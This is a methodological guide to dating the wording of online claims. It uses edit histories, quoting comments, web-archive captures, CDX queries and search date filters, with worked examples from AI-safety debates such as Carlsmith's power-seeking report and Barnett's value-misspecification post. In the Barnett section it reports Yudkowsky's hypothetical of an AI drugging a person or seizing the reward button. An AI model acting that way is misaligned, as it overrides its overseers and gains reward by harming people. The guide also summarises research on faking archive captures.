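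At least one imported page, *Arbital as single conversational locus* (alexei and Eric B, 2016), kept its authors' names and its old date, "last updated 20th Dec 2016". This kind of date is more useful than the one at the top of a forum post because, if the site changes it at each edit, every sentence on the page existed by 20 December 2016. The import seems to have kept readers' comments too, since an imported introduction to Arbital includes suggestions about features the site might copy from other discussion software.

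Anyone can still propose edits to the imported pages, though the team set a higher bar for edits to the best pages. A correction made in 2026 would presumably replace the 2016 date at the top, and a reader would then need the page's edit history. According to the announcement, that history covers edits to a page's main text, summaries and alternative versions (called "lenses"). The announcement doesn't specify whether it includes edits made on Arbital.

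Nobody could log in to Arbital in its last few years, so ordinary users could not have changed its pages shortly before the import to LessWrong. A commenter described a mirror of Arbital as "created many years ago", so a sentence that appears both there and on LessWrong is unlikely to be a recent addition.

A later description of an old page can also introduce new wording. In 2025, the LessWrong team remarked in its list of recommended articles that current terminology would call the subject of Arbital's "Context disaster" page "misgeneralization". Anyone who copied that remark as part of the article would credit Arbital with using the later term years early. The old page may well contain the idea, but a reader has to find it in the page's original wording.

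### Book editions that replaced the posts

A book usually preserves a text while the web page changes, but LessWrong updated its old posts to match the two volumes that MIRI reissued. A post that Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 can therefore contain a sentence that he or an editor wrote more than ten years later, even though the page is still dated 2007.

To date a sentence in one of those posts, a reader should compare at least the current LessWrong version, the version it replaced, and the original on Overcoming Bias, if an archive has it. A sentence that appears only in the current version should get the date of the new edition unless other evidence shows it is older. A sentence in all three is as old as the Overcoming Bias copy. If a sentence is in the replaced version but no earlier copy survives, the reader can be certain only that it predates the replacement.

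A book is easier to use if nobody copied its text back to the site. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about how suddenly AI might transform the world, and MIRI published the exchange as an e-book with the comments. Yudkowsky's posts moved to LessWrong, so the book is convenient for checking them for later changes. It lists MIRI as the publisher, so this edition is also from 2013 or later. If the book and the page match, the words existed by the time of the edition, but the editors could have corrected the posts before printing them.

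### A worked example: Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on whether AI systems might seek power in ways that permanently disempower humanity. He broke the argument into six premises, gave each a probability, and arrived at an overall probability of catastrophe by 2070. That overall estimate changed between the report's first publication and the arXiv version.

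| Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2021 | Carlsmith links to a public Google document on the Effective Altruism Forum | About 5% |
| 30 April 2021 | Rob Bensinger quotes the estimate in a comment | About 5% |
| May 2022 | Carlsmith adds a note to the report | Over 10% |
| June 2022 | The report appears on arXiv | About 5% in the main text, over 10% in the note |

The first two rows come from a mirror of the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021). The arXiv copy has a new title, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), but still has "April 2021" on its title page. Its abstract gives both figures, with the higher one in a bracket that begins "May 2022 update".

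Other writers have dated the report by the arXiv copy. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) cites it as "Carlsmith (2022)", which is a normal way to cite an arXiv paper but makes the original estimate look about fourteen months later than it was. Carlsmith had already published an estimate of about 5% before January 2022, but a reader who went by the arXiv date to find out how worried he was before a model released that month would conclude that he had not yet published one.

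The title page can cause the opposite mistake. A reader who combines its date, "April 2021", with the abstract's "over 10%" will conclude that Carlsmith gave the higher figure a year before he did. It would also be wrong to write that he put the risk at 5% in June 2022, because he had publicly abandoned that number by then. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, avoids both errors by giving his estimate as about 5% in the report written in 2021 and over 10% a year later.

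Bensinger's comment is the best evidence for the lower figure. The sentence he quoted is also in the arXiv copy, including the slip "~5% percent", so it was written by 30 April 2021 at the latest (assuming that Bensinger did not edit the comment afterwards). Carlsmith's reply of 1 May also fits the lower figure, because he treated a probability above 10% as other people's view and said only that it fell within his own range of 0.1% to 40%. Including a number in a range is a much weaker claim than giving it as a best guess, so the range is weak evidence that he had held the higher estimate all along.

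The note with the higher figure refers back to April 2021, so it must have been written after the first publication. Carlsmith typed the note's date himself. If the note was in the first version uploaded to arXiv, that copy supports his date by showing that the note existed by June 2022.

None of this dates the rest of the report to April 2021. The footnote that Carlsmith called 178 in his reply of 1 May had become 179 by 7 May, so he was still editing the Google document after he shared it. He also told Bensinger that he might revise the text to emphasise the higher estimates more. If nobody quoted a sentence of the arXiv copy in 2021, it could have been added later, and you would need the document's version history or a saved copy to rule that out.

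## Using comments, replies and links to date a post's wording

A comment that quotes a sentence from a forum post shows that the sentence existed by the time of the comment, provided nobody has edited the comment since. The comment has its own timestamp and was usually written by someone other than the poster. Similarly, Bensinger's comment is better evidence for the 5% estimate than the title page of Carlsmith's report, because Carlsmith could edit his Google document at any time but couldn't edit the comment.

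A comment that quotes a post can help date the post's wording even if the commenter is poorly informed or can't be identified. In the comments on Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), one reader asked whether Yudkowsky was using the right account, since it had only one comment, and another pointed to a tweet suggesting the account was really his. Anyone crediting Yudkowsky with the comment's argument has to settle that question, but it doesn't affect the date of a sentence quoted in the comment, because the site records when the comment was posted.

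### Collecting quotations and matching them

The oldest comments are the place to start, followed by posts and comments elsewhere that link to the page. GreaterWrong lists these links under a post, with times in UTC. The list for Barnett's post includes a comment from 20:29 on 5 October 2023 and a newsletter from 12 October. A link shows at most that the page existed at that time, so dating the wording requires a comment or post that quotes it.

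The next step is to search those texts for fragments of the claim. A distinctive phrase of five or six words works better than the whole sentence, because people often quote half a sentence or cut the middle out. If the commenter of 24 May had quoted only the end of Ines's sentence, "it will hide others as well", the quote would date the word "will", but Ines could still have rewritten the first half, which names the model and the condition, after seeing the preprint.

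The next step is to compare each quotation with the current text word by word. If the two match, the quoted words are at least as old as the comment. If they differ, either the author changed the post or the commenter misquoted it. If two independent quotations differ from the current text in the same way, the author probably changed the post.

A paraphrase can't date a post's wording. Zvi Mowshowitz posted a draft item for his newsletter as a comment under Barnett's post. He summarized Barnett as thinking that MIRI-style people who refuse to change their minds are "being dense". The current post contains nothing that rude, and another commenter replied that Mowshowitz had misunderstood the argument. Barnett may never have made the claim in the summary, so the comment's date, though reliable, can't be used to date what he wrote.

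Sentences that nobody quoted belong on a separate list. They may well be original, but the comments can't show it. Readers mostly quote what they want to dispute, so definitions and caveats tend to go unquoted. Those are also the sentences an author is most likely to add after a misunderstanding.

An author's quotation of their own post is weaker evidence than a stranger's, because the author can edit both the post and the quotation. It is stronger if opponents replied without disputing the quotation, since they had a motive to point out that the passage was new.

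Comments occasionally help establish the earliest possible date too. If a reader complained on 21 May that Ines's post never defined "hide", and the post now has a definition, Ines probably added it after that date. This is only a clue, because the reader may have overlooked the definition. The evidence is much stronger if the author admits that something is missing.

### Whether the comment itself has changed

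One of the comments listed as linking to Barnett's post is dated 20 April 2023, more than five months before the post existed. Somebody must have added the link later, so a LessWrong comment evidently keeps its original posting date when it is edited. A quotation added to an old comment would look older than it is.

Quotations in replies can reveal later edits to a comment. In a reply to Bensinger, Barnett restated his main claim in a sentence that now contains "MIRI people said". Bensinger's reply quotes the sentence with "MIRI said", and so does a commenter elsewhere in the thread. The most likely explanation is that Barnett added "people" after they copied it. The second commenter might have copied Bensinger rather than Barnett, in which case only Bensinger's quotation is independent evidence of the earlier wording.

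In the same thread Barnett labelled another addition "ETA", for "edited to add". Many people on the forum label their additions this way, but they don't have to, and the sentence about "MIRI people" has no label.

The 2017–18 import apparently lost the old site's mark for edited comments, so a comment from 2012 may look untouched today even if it was edited. A copy of the page from before the import might still show the mark, which would reveal that the comment was edited but not which words changed.

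It is unconfirmed whether the current software marks edited comments or lets the public read their earlier versions. A reader can try the revision query for posts with "comment" in place of "post". A simpler test is to publish a comment, change a word an hour later, and look at the page while logged out. If the edit isn't visible, a single quotation in a comment by an interested party deserves some suspicion, and it is worth looking for a second quotation by somebody else.

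The earliest comment to quote a sentence from a post may since have been deleted. If that comment had replies, any words they quoted from it may be all that survives of it. A thread with no early quotations is therefore poor evidence that the sentence was missing from the post. Losing only a commenter's name is less of a problem. One comment under Barnett's post is signed "[anonymous]", perhaps because the user closed the account, but its text is still there.

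### Comments on an older version of the post

LessWrong needs some record of which version each comment answered in order to mark older comments as outdated after a major update. Where readers can see that version, they can compare the comment with the text the commenter read.

Comments marked as outdated are worth reading closely because they can help date a post's wording. If one quotes a sentence that still matches the current page, this shows that the sentence was there before the rewrite, while a quotation that no longer matches may preserve the old wording.

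A comment without the mark may still refer to text that has changed, because only major updates trigger the mark. If Ines changed "may" to "will" as a patch, a comment quoting "may" would not be marked, and a later reader might think the commenter had misquoted her.

### A worked example: Barnett's post on value misspecification

In his post, Barnett argues that people at MIRI used to expect two things to be hard. The first was writing down an explicit function that could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, which he calls the value identification problem. The second was getting an AI to care about that function. OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer ethical questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant, so Barnett concluded that the first problem was easier than MIRI people had portrayed it, and that they should become somewhat more optimistic.

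Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people. Barnett answered that he had never accused Yudkowsky of expecting this. The post now opens with an "ETA" paragraph making the same denial, so a reader might suspect that Barnett invented the caveat after Yudkowsky objected. In October 2024 a commenter defending Barnett noted that the post had "been edited over time" and that he could speak only to the current version. Readers can use the comments under the post to trace its earlier wording.

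| Passage in the current post | Evidence in the comments | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| "I distinctly recall MIRI people making a big deal" about value identification | Bensinger quotes it in order to dispute it | In the post by the time of his comment |
| The paragraph that begins "I'm not arguing that GPT-4 actually cares" | A commenter quotes all of it and asks what it implies | In the post by the time of that comment |
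| GPT-4 is "pretty good at extracting preferences from human data" | A commenter quotes these words | These words were in the post by then |
| The denial in the third conclusion | Barnett quotes it to Yudkowsky | In the post by the time of Barnett's reply |
| The opening "ETA" paragraph | It links to a summary that a user called Linch wrote in the comments | The link, at least, is a later addition |
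| The Arbital passage in the fourth footnote | Barnett calls it additional to the quotes in the post | Added after that comment |
| The note asking people to read the post carefully | Nobody seems to quote it | Undated |

The time on each comment is the latest possible date for the words it quotes. The link in the "ETA" paragraph gives an earliest possible date instead, because Barnett can't have linked to Linch's summary before Linch wrote it. Linch said that he understood the post's main point only after reading another user's comment, so the summary is also later than that comment. The first sentence of the paragraph could be older than the link, since people sometimes add to an "ETA" more than once.

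The denial is almost certainly older than the "ETA" paragraph. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Barnett pasted two passages from the post in which he accepted that MIRI people had not expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. He could have added them to the post after Yudkowsky commented and before he replied. But Nate Soares of MIRI, who was arguing against him, apologised for making him repeat himself, which would be strange if the distinction had just appeared. The sentence that Bensinger quoted also begins with "However", so it must have followed a concession, and in the current version the sentence before it is one of the two passages Barnett pasted.

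The available evidence suggests that the later edit moved an existing caveat to a more prominent place. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because both Soares and Bensinger wrote after Yudkowsky. The first stored version of the post would show whether the caveat was already there.

The fourth footnote defines value identification and supports the definition with a passage from an Arbital page called "Problem of fully updated deference". Bensinger had complained that Arbital's page on value identification was a three-sentence stub, and that he could find no use of the term on MIRI's website. Barnett later quoted the passage in the discussion and wrote that his thesis rested on the quotes in the post "in addition to the one I provided here", so the passage was not yet in the post when he wrote that comment.

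The definition at the start of the footnote probably came from the comments too. It is nearly identical to Barnett's clarification to Bensinger, who thanked him for it as if it were new. Barnett might instead have copied it from the post into his comment. Either way, the wording was public once he had commented, so the comment's date can be used for the claim even if he added the definition to the post later.

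The first readers apparently had a less explicit text than the current post, which matters for judging the critics and may explain why so many intelligent people seem to have misread it. About a year later, Barnett wrote in a comment that he had been "too careless with my language" and that people had misread him in a predictable way. He then restated his main point, and warned that the restatement was not identical to the post. The restatement's wording therefore dates from that comment, not from October 2023, even though it appears under the October post.

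Barnett's post also helps date the wording of an older essay, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". It quotes several sentences from the essay, including one about how the owner of the device "failed to ask for what you really wanted". If those quotations were in the post from the start, the sentences existed seven months before Yudkowsky added his note of May 2024. Barnett had no reason to improve the wording he quoted, since he was using the essay against its author.

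### Calling a 2007 argument "outer alignment"

In October 2024 Barnett commented under the essay to answer Yudkowsky's note. He wrote that his own post had been about value identification, which people had also called value specification and, in narrow contexts, "outer alignment". Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the system to pursue it.

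Barnett asked readers to imagine a function that takes any state of the world and reliably returns how good it is. An AI would then need to care only about that function, which is simple to point to, rather than about human values in all their complexity. He thought recent language models had made progress towards such a function.

Yudkowsky replied that the function would not reduce the complexity of what has to get inside the AI, which was the essay's only subject. He also said that nobody can attach a function to an AI directly. The function has to exist physically, for example as a person pressing a button, and the AI may discover that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well.

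Barnett took this to mean that inner alignment is still hard, which he thought did not refute his narrower point about outer alignment. He maintained that the essay clearly portrayed an outer alignment problem. Yudkowsky objected that criticising the essay in those terms was anachronistic, because someone else had invented the distinction years after the essay, and he did not consider it a clean one. Barnett answered that he had used the term only to describe the problem in the text, and had never claimed that Yudkowsky was thinking of "outer alignment" in 2007.

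Barnett is right that a later term can fairly describe an older argument, and one way to check is to restate the argument in its original words. In the 2007 essay, the owner of the Outcome Pump asks for his mother to be far from the building but forgets to ask for her to be alive. The essay therefore includes the difficulty of stating everything one wants, but not the idea that a complete statement would solve a separate part of the alignment problem. The term "outer alignment" suggests that idea because it is paired with "inner alignment", so Yudkowsky's objection has merit on this point.

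Barnett needs other texts for the second idea, and he cites some, mostly from 2016 and 2017. The commenter who defended him similarly said that Barnett was criticizing MIRI's position in those years and had used the older essay only as supporting evidence. The two men were partly arguing about claims with different dates.

Even the original words leave room for disagreement. Another commenter set out two arguments that both start from the complexity of human values:

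- An AI acquires its values through a process that nobody knows how to steer, and something so complex is unlikely to turn up by chance.
- The more complex human values are, the harder it is to point an AI at them.

A commenter replied that the first argument hardly depends on human values being complex. If it takes $N$ bits to describe human values, there are $2^N$ strings of that length and only one is right, so even a fairly simple set of values would be very unlikely to arise by chance. GPT-4's grasp of ethics is mainly relevant to the second argument, because it might make complex values easy to point at. We can't tell from the essay's date which argument its author had in mind.

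Yudkowsky also described his old views in newer words. In the 2023 thread he wished somebody had archived all the past conversations in one place, so he could show how often he had separated prediction from preference, "as I would now term it". Such an archive would establish what he wrote and when, but readers would still have to decide whether the old wording drew the same distinction.

Barnett and another commenter disagreed about the meaning of a 2010 exchange, although nobody disputed its date. Someone had written that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky replied "Well said." Barnett took this as some support for the view that Yudkowsky had expected machines to understand language only shortly before superintelligence, and had considered language understanding a major part of the alignment problem. The other commenter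 quoted the rest of the original paragraph, which described how computers went from playing legal chess to beating grandmasters in a few decades. He read the remark as a forecast that superintelligence would arrive soon after language understanding, with no bearing on alignment.

In a later review of Barnett's post, a reader argued that someone who read Yudkowsky's early essays in 2024 would know what they said better than someone relying on memories of reading them in 2008. That is true of the 2024 text, but whether it is true of the 2008 text depends on whether anyone edited the essays in between.

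## Checking a web archive capture

A web archive can show whether anyone edited an essay between 2008 and 2024, if it saved the page at useful times. The timestamp on a saved copy is usually right for the main text but may be wrong for other parts of the screen, so it helps to know how the archive produces the displayed page.

### How an archive makes a capture

Most captures come from a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, by Aturban, Klein and colleagues, explains that the crawler takes an address from a queue, downloads whatever the server returns, and saves it in a WARC (Web ARChive) file. The crawler then adds any new addresses linked from the page to the queue. People can also request a capture. The Wayback Machine accepts requests through Save Page Now, and some smaller archives store only the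 pages that users submit.

When somebody opens a capture, replay software extracts the page from the WARC file, adds a banner with the date, and rewrites the page's links to lead to other stored copies instead of the live web. The archive rebuilds the page at every visit, and the result can differ each time.

### What the timestamp means

The address of a Wayback Machine capture contains 14 digits, which give the year, month, day, hour, minute and second. In the example from Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine*, 20000229123340 means 29 February 2000 at 12:33:40. The times are in UTC, according to a copy of Wikipedia's page *Help:Using the Wayback Machine*.

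The digits record when the crawler fetched the main page, so they give a latest possible date for every sentence in it.

Some captures also preserve a Last-Modified time, which is when the original site's server says the file last changed. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) distinguishes this from the capture time. If an archive fetched an essay in 2006 and the server gave a Last-Modified time in 2003, the text is probably from 2003 or earlier. This can help with old essays on personal sites, although the reported time is sometimes wrong and the author may control the server. Pages generated on request, such as forum threads, usually have no Last-Modified time.

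The digits in the address are a better guide to a capture's date than the date a reader clicked on, because the archive opens the nearest capture if it has none from the chosen date. *Evaluating Sliding and Sticky Target Policies by Measuring Temporal Drift* (Ainsworth and Nelson, 2013) describes how the date drifts as a visitor follows links from one stored page to another. Someone who opens a 2012 copy of LessWrong's front page and clicks on an essay may be reading the essay's 2016 text. According to the help page, the Wayback Machine may also fetch a linked page from the live web if it has no copy. The digits are therefore worth checking again after every click.

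### Bracketing a change between two captures

Replacing the 14 digits with an asterisk brings up a list of a page's captures. For a list that a program can read, the Wayback Machine has an interface called the CDX API. The personal notes titled *Wayback Machine* give the form of the request, which goes to the archive's own domain:

```
/cdx/search/cdx?url=PAGE_ADDRESS&matchType=exact&output=json
```

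Each row of the results has the capture's timestamp, a hash of its content and the status code that the site's server returned, where 200 means success and 404 means the server found no page. Rows with error codes can be skipped. If two rows have the same hash, their captures are identical, so only one needs reading. A new comment on a forum page would probably change the hash too, so different hashes don't show that the author edited the post.

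The address of a LessWrong post usually ends with words from its title, and the title can change. Searching the archive for only the part of the address up to and including the post's identifier, with "prefix" matching instead of "exact", should find captures under every version of the title.

The reader then looks for the last capture without the sentence and the first capture with it. Suppose that Ines published her post in 2025 and that the archive has three captures from that spring:

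| Timestamp | Time in UTC | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 20250521031512 | 21 May, 03:15:12 | "it may hide others as well" |
| 20250527184047 | 27 May, 18:40:47 | "it will hide others as well" |
| 20250604090210 | 4 June, 09:02:10 | "it will hide others as well" |

Ines changed "may" to "will" between the first capture, on 21 May, and the second, on 27 May, a window of 6 days, 15 hours and 25 minutes. The laboratory's preprint came out on 1 June, so the stronger wording was written before the result was published. Without the 27 May capture, the window would run from 21 May to 4 June and include the preprint's publication, so we could not tell from the captures which came first.

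In general, if $a$ is the time of the last capture without the wording and $b$ the time of the first capture with it, the page changed at some time $t$ with

$$a < t \le b.$$

The wording is early enough if the first capture containing it was made before the cut-off. If the last capture before the wording appeared was made on or after the cut-off, the wording reached this page too late, but the author may have written it earlier somewhere else. The time between these two captures depends only on when the archive captured the page.

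A page may have hundreds of captures. Checking the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, takes about eight steps to find the two consecutive captures among 200 between which the sentence appeared ($\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$). This works only if the author added the sentence once and left it there. If there is any sign that the author removed and restored it, somebody has to check every capture, preferably with a short program.

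A page's list of captures can get shorter. Brunelle and Nelson, in *An Evaluation of Caching Policies for Memento TimeMaps*, give three possible reasons: the archive has withdrawn some captures, it has reorganised its collection, or a temporary error has occurred. A list that is missing an expected capture is worth requesting again the next day, and a useful list is worth saving.

### Pages that mix parts from different times

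A web page consists of a main HTML file and other files that the browser fetches separately, such as images, style sheets and scripts. Crawlers seldom fetch all of these at once. To rebuild the page, replay software uses the capture of each other file that is nearest in time to the main file, and shows the main file's date above the result.

Ainsworth and colleagues describe a weather forecast page that the Internet Archive captured on 9 December 2004. The rebuilt page shows icons for cloud and a chance of rain beside a satellite image of clear skies, which the archive fetched nine months later. The page's oldest part dates from 1.8 months before the main file, and its newest part dates from 8.1 years after it.

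The Last-Modified time can show whether a late part belongs on the page. Let $T_0$ be when the archive fetched the main file, $T_i$ when it fetched the part, and $L_i$ when the part last changed. If

$$L_i \le T_0 < T_i,$$

the part already existed in its stored form at $T_0$, so nothing is wrong even if $T_i$ is years later. If $T_0 < L_i \le T_i$, the page shows something that did not yet exist in that form. The archive's nearest copy of a company logo may be five years too new and still be the right logo.

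To measure how common such mixtures are, Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2015), in *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Archived Pages*, started from a sample of 4,000 web addresses, of which 2,756 were in at least one archive. They took one capture per month for each address, which gave 82,425 successful captures of main pages with about 20 embedded parts each. They rebuilt every page in two ways, first by choosing the nearest capture of each part, as the Wayback Machine did, and then by using Last-Modified times to look for a better match. These are the results when all parts came from a single archive:

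| Did the part exist in that form when the archive fetched the main page? | Nearest capture | With Last-Modified times |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrably yes | 47.0% | 65.2% |
| Possibly | 37.5% | 18.4% |
| Probably not | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Demonstrably not | 7.6% | 8.6% |

The team's conference paper, *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), reports that at most 38.7% of archived pages were consistent in time, and at most 17.9% were both consistent and complete. Using several archives filled some of the gaps but made the pages less consistent.

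One missing image is enough to make a page incomplete, so the title does not show that four in five captures have the wrong text. The 2015 slides left open how many of the inconsistencies matter. If the sentence being dated is in the main HTML file, the archive fetched it at the time in the timestamp, even if an advertisement elsewhere on the page is from 2013.

Sometimes a page's main file holds only a frame and a script that requests the text from another address. The archive then stores the text separately, with its own capture time, and the replay software may put wording from September inside a page captured in May. A browser-based crawler can capture text that scripts load, but a conventional crawler can miss it because it doesn't run scripts as a browser would. According to Weigle (2023), combining the results of the two types can cause mismatches in time. Save Page Now began using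 a browser-based crawler in October 2019, but the Wayback Machine's large crawls still used a conventional one when she gave her talk.

The simplest check is to open the capture's source code in the browser and search it for the sentence. If the sentence is there, the timestamp in the address applies to it. If it appears on screen but not in the source, a script loaded it, and its date needs separate evidence.

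The Wayback Machine's toolbar also has an "About this capture" link, which lists the difference in capture time between the main page and each of its parts. In 2017, when the feature was new, the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Playback… now with Timestamps!* said that the list covered images, scripts, style sheets and frames. The list may therefore omit text that a script requests as data. Mark Graham of the Wayback Machine told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that people can trust the date of a stored page, but that its elements may each have a different timestamp.

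### Forum pages stored without their text

Forums that depend on JavaScript can produce captures without the post's text. One stored copy of the Alignment Forum's page for *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* contains only the site's name, a login link, the essay's title and a request to enable JavaScript.

A program that searched this copy for "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality" would not find the sentence. Someone who used the copy as the last capture without the sentence would date the sentence years too late. The copy shows only that a page with this title existed at the address. Before using any capture to show that a sentence was missing, a reader should check that it contains the paragraphs on either side of where the sentence would appear.

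The archive may have a fuller copy under another address. The essay first appeared on Overcoming Bias, so its 2007 address there is the most promising. A post from the months around LessWrong's change of software may have captures under LesserWrong, and a post on the Alignment Forum also has a LessWrong address.

Captures of GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, may also help. The live mirror changes along with LessWrong, but a 2019 capture would preserve what it showed in 2019. It is unconfirmed how many GreaterWrong pages the archives hold, or whether those captures include the text more often than captures of LessWrong do.

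Other archives may also have used a crawler that could read the page. Aturban and colleagues studied 17 public archives, including Arquivo.pt in Portugal, the UK Web Archive and Perma.cc. Memento aggregators search many archives at once and combine the lists of captures. The Library of Congress also has a collection, and its *Tips on Searching the Web Archive* explains how to narrow a search by editing the dates in the address. But only 29.5% of addresses in the 2015 sample were in more than one archive.

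### Why a missing capture proves nothing

In April 2026, Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reported how much of a large sample of the web the Wayback Machine held. The 5.4 million addresses came from a Pew Research Center study of pages from 2013 to 2023:

| | Still on the live web | Gone from the live web |
|---|---|---|
| In the Wayback Machine | 56% | 16% |
| Not in the Wayback Machine | 18% | 10% |

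28% of the addresses had no capture. Coverage was worse for older pages. Among general web pages from 2013, 38% had disappeared from the live web, and the archive had copies of only about 38% of those. The figures for the last three years of the sample look much better, but this is partly because the archive had imported recent data from Common Crawl, which Pew also drew its sample from.

Even these figures overstate how often an archive can date a sentence. The analysis checked the captures' status codes but not their contents, so a forum page captured with nothing but its title would count as archived. A page also counts if its only capture came years after the edit being dated.

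Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, analysed 27.3 million addresses in the Wayback Machine. The median address had seven captures, and about 6.4 million had only one. The archive did not visit 83% of them in 2021. It kept revisiting a site's home page for 14 years on average, but pages deeper in a site, such as forum posts, for only three.

An archive can easily miss a wording if it visits a page only every 60 days, on days unrelated to the author's edits. Ines's post was public for 12 days before the preprint, so the chance of a visit in that time would be $12/60$, or 20%. There would be an 80% chance of having no capture from before the preprint, even if the sentence had been in the post from the start.

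The archive may also have been unable to capture the page. The Internet Archive lists script-heavy pages, login walls, paywalls, late discovery and sites that block crawlers among the causes of gaps. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Wayback Machine* describes news sites that blocked the archive because they feared AI companies would collect their articles through it. Much early commentary on AI results appears on news sites, so the public record of that commentary may be thinner for 2025 and 2026 than for earlier years. Site owners can also ask an archive to remove existing captures.

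A complete capture that lacks the sentence is better evidence, because it shows that the sentence was not on that page when the capture was made.

### Search engines' date filters

When the archives have no capture of a page, a search engine's date filter is an unreliable substitute. Google has a "before:" filter, and DuckDuckGo lets users set a range of dates. Researchers who test how well language models forecast events have used these filters to keep the answers out of the search results, but recent studies have found that the filters often fail.

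El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 Metaculus forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For each question, they limited searches to dates before it opened and collected about 100 pages per search engine. A language model then checked every page for information from after that date.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
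|---|---|---|
| Pages checked | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Pages found by searches with a cut-off date can contain later information, mainly for the same reasons that forum posts do. A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, had grown to include launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had a box of related stories with news from December 2023. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. For cut-offs in 2021 and 2022, more than 46% of the pages Google returned contained information from after the cut-off, compared with 26.6% for 2025, presumably because older pages have had longer to change.

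The leaks made the forecasts more accurate. The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.242 when it read only clean pages, and 0.108 when it read only pages that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it.

The exact percentages are less certain than the general result. On a sample of 134 pages, the checking model gave the same grade as human reviewers 76.1% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

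*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search limited to January through September 2024 that returned a page mentioning Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize. The page was supposedly from 14 January, but the Nobel committee didn't announce the prize until October.

Checking the text of each result works much better than trusting its date. *OracleProto* (2026) is a test system that removes search results containing later information. An audit of 10,000 results it had kept found 137 that still stated later facts. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no others in a sample of 1,000 results that had passed the audit.

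Checking a page for mentions of later events does little to date a claim. It catches a page that mentions Finland's entry into NATO, but if Ines changes "may" to "will" after reading the preprint, her sentence still mentions no later event. The audits therefore don't measure how many pages were quietly reworded, which is the more relevant problem here. A date filter is still useful for finding old pages that might contain a claim, as long as the claim's date comes from another source.

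### Captures that somebody has altered

A capture is strong evidence because the page's author normally can't change it. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, tested this on eight archives, including the Wayback Machine, Archive.today and Perma.cc. They built websites, submitted them to the archives, and tried to control what the captures showed. All eight archives had at least one of the weaknesses they looked for.

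Some methods of faking a capture change what it displays after the archive has made it. For example, an author could publish a page that refers to a file that doesn't exist yet and have the archive store the page. After the result comes out, the author puts a correct "prediction" in the file and has the archive store that too. When a visitor opens the old capture, the replay software looks for the copy of the file closest in date, finds the new one, and displays its text under the old date. Other methods use scripts that keep running inside the capture, or that fetch text from a server outside the archive.

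The site can also detect an archive's crawler and give it a different page from the one people see. This is less of a problem for dating a claim, because whatever the crawler received did exist at that moment, but the capture would not show what the public could read.

These demonstrations don't show that anyone has faked a prediction this way. The method also requires control over the page's code, which the owner of a personal blog has, but someone who writes a LessWrong post presumably can't add scripts to it. Searching the source code for the sentence is therefore worthwhile when the capture is of a personal site, even if the page looks simple.

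An archive's operator has more power over its captures than any site owner, and there is one documented case of an operator using that power to alter them. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that Archive.today, which is unrelated to the Internet Archive, began using its visitors' browsers in January 2026 to flood a small blog with traffic. While Wikipedia's editors were debating what to do, evidence emerged on 18 February that the operator had changed some stored pages, replacing one of his own aliases with the name of the blog's owner, Jani Patokallio. Two days later the editors decided to stop using the archive and remove almost 700,000 links to it. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* described the changes as apparently deliberate and intended to discredit Patokallio. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia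 officially blacklists all links to Archive Today*, the altered captures were of another person's blog post that Patokallio had mentioned.

In a dispute about who predicted what, a capture from Archive.today should not be the only evidence. Its operator has shown that he will change some captures when he has a motive, and outsiders can't tell which ones he has changed. Most of the captures are probably accurate. In the discussion under Mitchsavl's article, one editor objected that a single incident in unusual circumstances doesn't show that the archive is unreliable in general.

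An archive sometimes stores only a forum page's title and a request for JavaScript, which makes the post harder to date. Archive.today may have the text of such a page, because it stores the page as it appears once loaded and removes the interactive features.

### Whether a hash can verify a capture

A false accusation of tampering is also hard to disprove. In December 2017 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid apologised for old blog posts about gay people. In April 2018, she and her lawyers claimed that somebody had tampered with her blog, its archived copies, or both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Aturban and colleagues use the case to argue that an independent check would have strengthened the archive's answer.

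In 2017, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced that he had timestamped the files in the Internet Archive's collections with OpenTimestamps. This system uses the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to rewrite, to show that a hash existed by a certain time. Anyone who downloads one of the files can hash it and confirm that it hasn't changed since it was timestamped. The announcement covered books, films, songs and computer programs, and Todd said he hoped to extend the method to captures of websites.

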